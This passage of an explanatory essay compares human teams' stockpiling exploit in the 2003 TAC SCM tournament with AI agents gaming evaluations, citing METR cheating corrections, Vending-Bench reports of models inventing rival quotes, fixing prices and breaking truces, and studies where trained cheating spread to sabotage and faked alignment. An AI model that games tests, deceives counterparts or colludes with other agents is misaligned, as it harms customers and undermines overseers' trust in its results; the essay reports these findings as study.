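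Cheating does not always distort a score so much. Anthropic (2026) corrected one of Claude Opus 4.6's scores from 53.1% to 53.0% after improved checks found three more cases of cheating.

METR had to ask whether a successful result showed that the model could do the task. The TAC organisers had no such doubt about the scores, because a stockpiler's profit was real under the rules. They therefore could not fix the results by marking the stockpilers' games as failures, and had to change the game itself.

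Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a closer parallel in subject matter, a test by the company Andon Labs in which a model runs a simulated vending business for a year. The model has to manage stock, prices and suppliers, much as a TAC SCM agent did. Andon also runs an "Arena" version in which models compete with one another. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Claude Opus 5 invented rival quotes when negotiating with suppliers, and it proposed or joined schemes to coordinate prices. It then broke 11 truces, compared with two for a GPT model and one for Kimi. At one point, it recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, a US antitrust law, but it later moved towards similar arrangements.

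Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that in other business simulations, Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8. With so few runs, some of the difference could be chance. Andon also suggests that Fable 5 may have colluded more because it interacted much more with the other agents.

These models could negotiate with their rivals, while TAC SCM manufacturers dealt only with suppliers and customers during a game. If the manufacturers could have made binding agreements, they might have agreed to limit their first-day orders. That would have raised their profits and given the organisers the kind of game they wanted. But agents that can make such agreements can also fix prices at the customers' expense.

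| | TAC SCM, 2003 | GPT-5.6 Sol in METR's tests | Models in Vending-Bench Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who finds the tactic? | Human teams | The model | The model |
| How quickly? | Over days or weeks, between games | During an attempt at a task | During a simulated business year |
| Are rivals present? | Yes, five | No | Yes, other models |
| Does it break a rule? | No | It uses a bug or a disallowed strategy | Price-fixing could be illegal outside the simulation |

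In all three settings, the designers had to examine what the agents did, because agents could score well through behaviour the designers did not want. The circumstances also affect how often such behaviour occurs. *Every Model Cheats* cites earlier METR results in which frontier models cheated in 0.7% of runs on a general set of tasks but in over 30% of runs on research engineering tasks.

The TAC organisers had weeks to notice stockpiling as it spread, and still didn't change the rules until the next year. But an AI model can find and use an exploit within a single attempt, before anyone has read the record of an earlier attempt.

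Dharna and colleagues write that human players may respect unstated limits through common sense, whereas an AI agent is limited only by what the designers have implemented. The TAC teams showed little of this restraint. Most took the first-day bargain, and Michigan's team held back only until the semifinals.

Training can also make agents exploit their environments more often, a complication that the 2003 tournament did not have. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning intended to improve their reasoning. The trained models gamed their specifications 32% to 170% more often. Part of the increase may reflect greater ability, since the models without this training sometimes could not get far enough in a task to exploit it.

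Learning an exploit may also change how a model behaves elsewhere. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) summarises a 2025 study in which MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on programming tasks that it could cheat on. After the model learned to cheat, it also attempted sabotage and pretended to share its developers' aims in some tests, although certain changes to the training reduced these effects. TacTex's successful stockpiling did not change the rest of the program in this way. Its first-day orders were separate from its methods for later buying, and its developers could rewrite them overnight.
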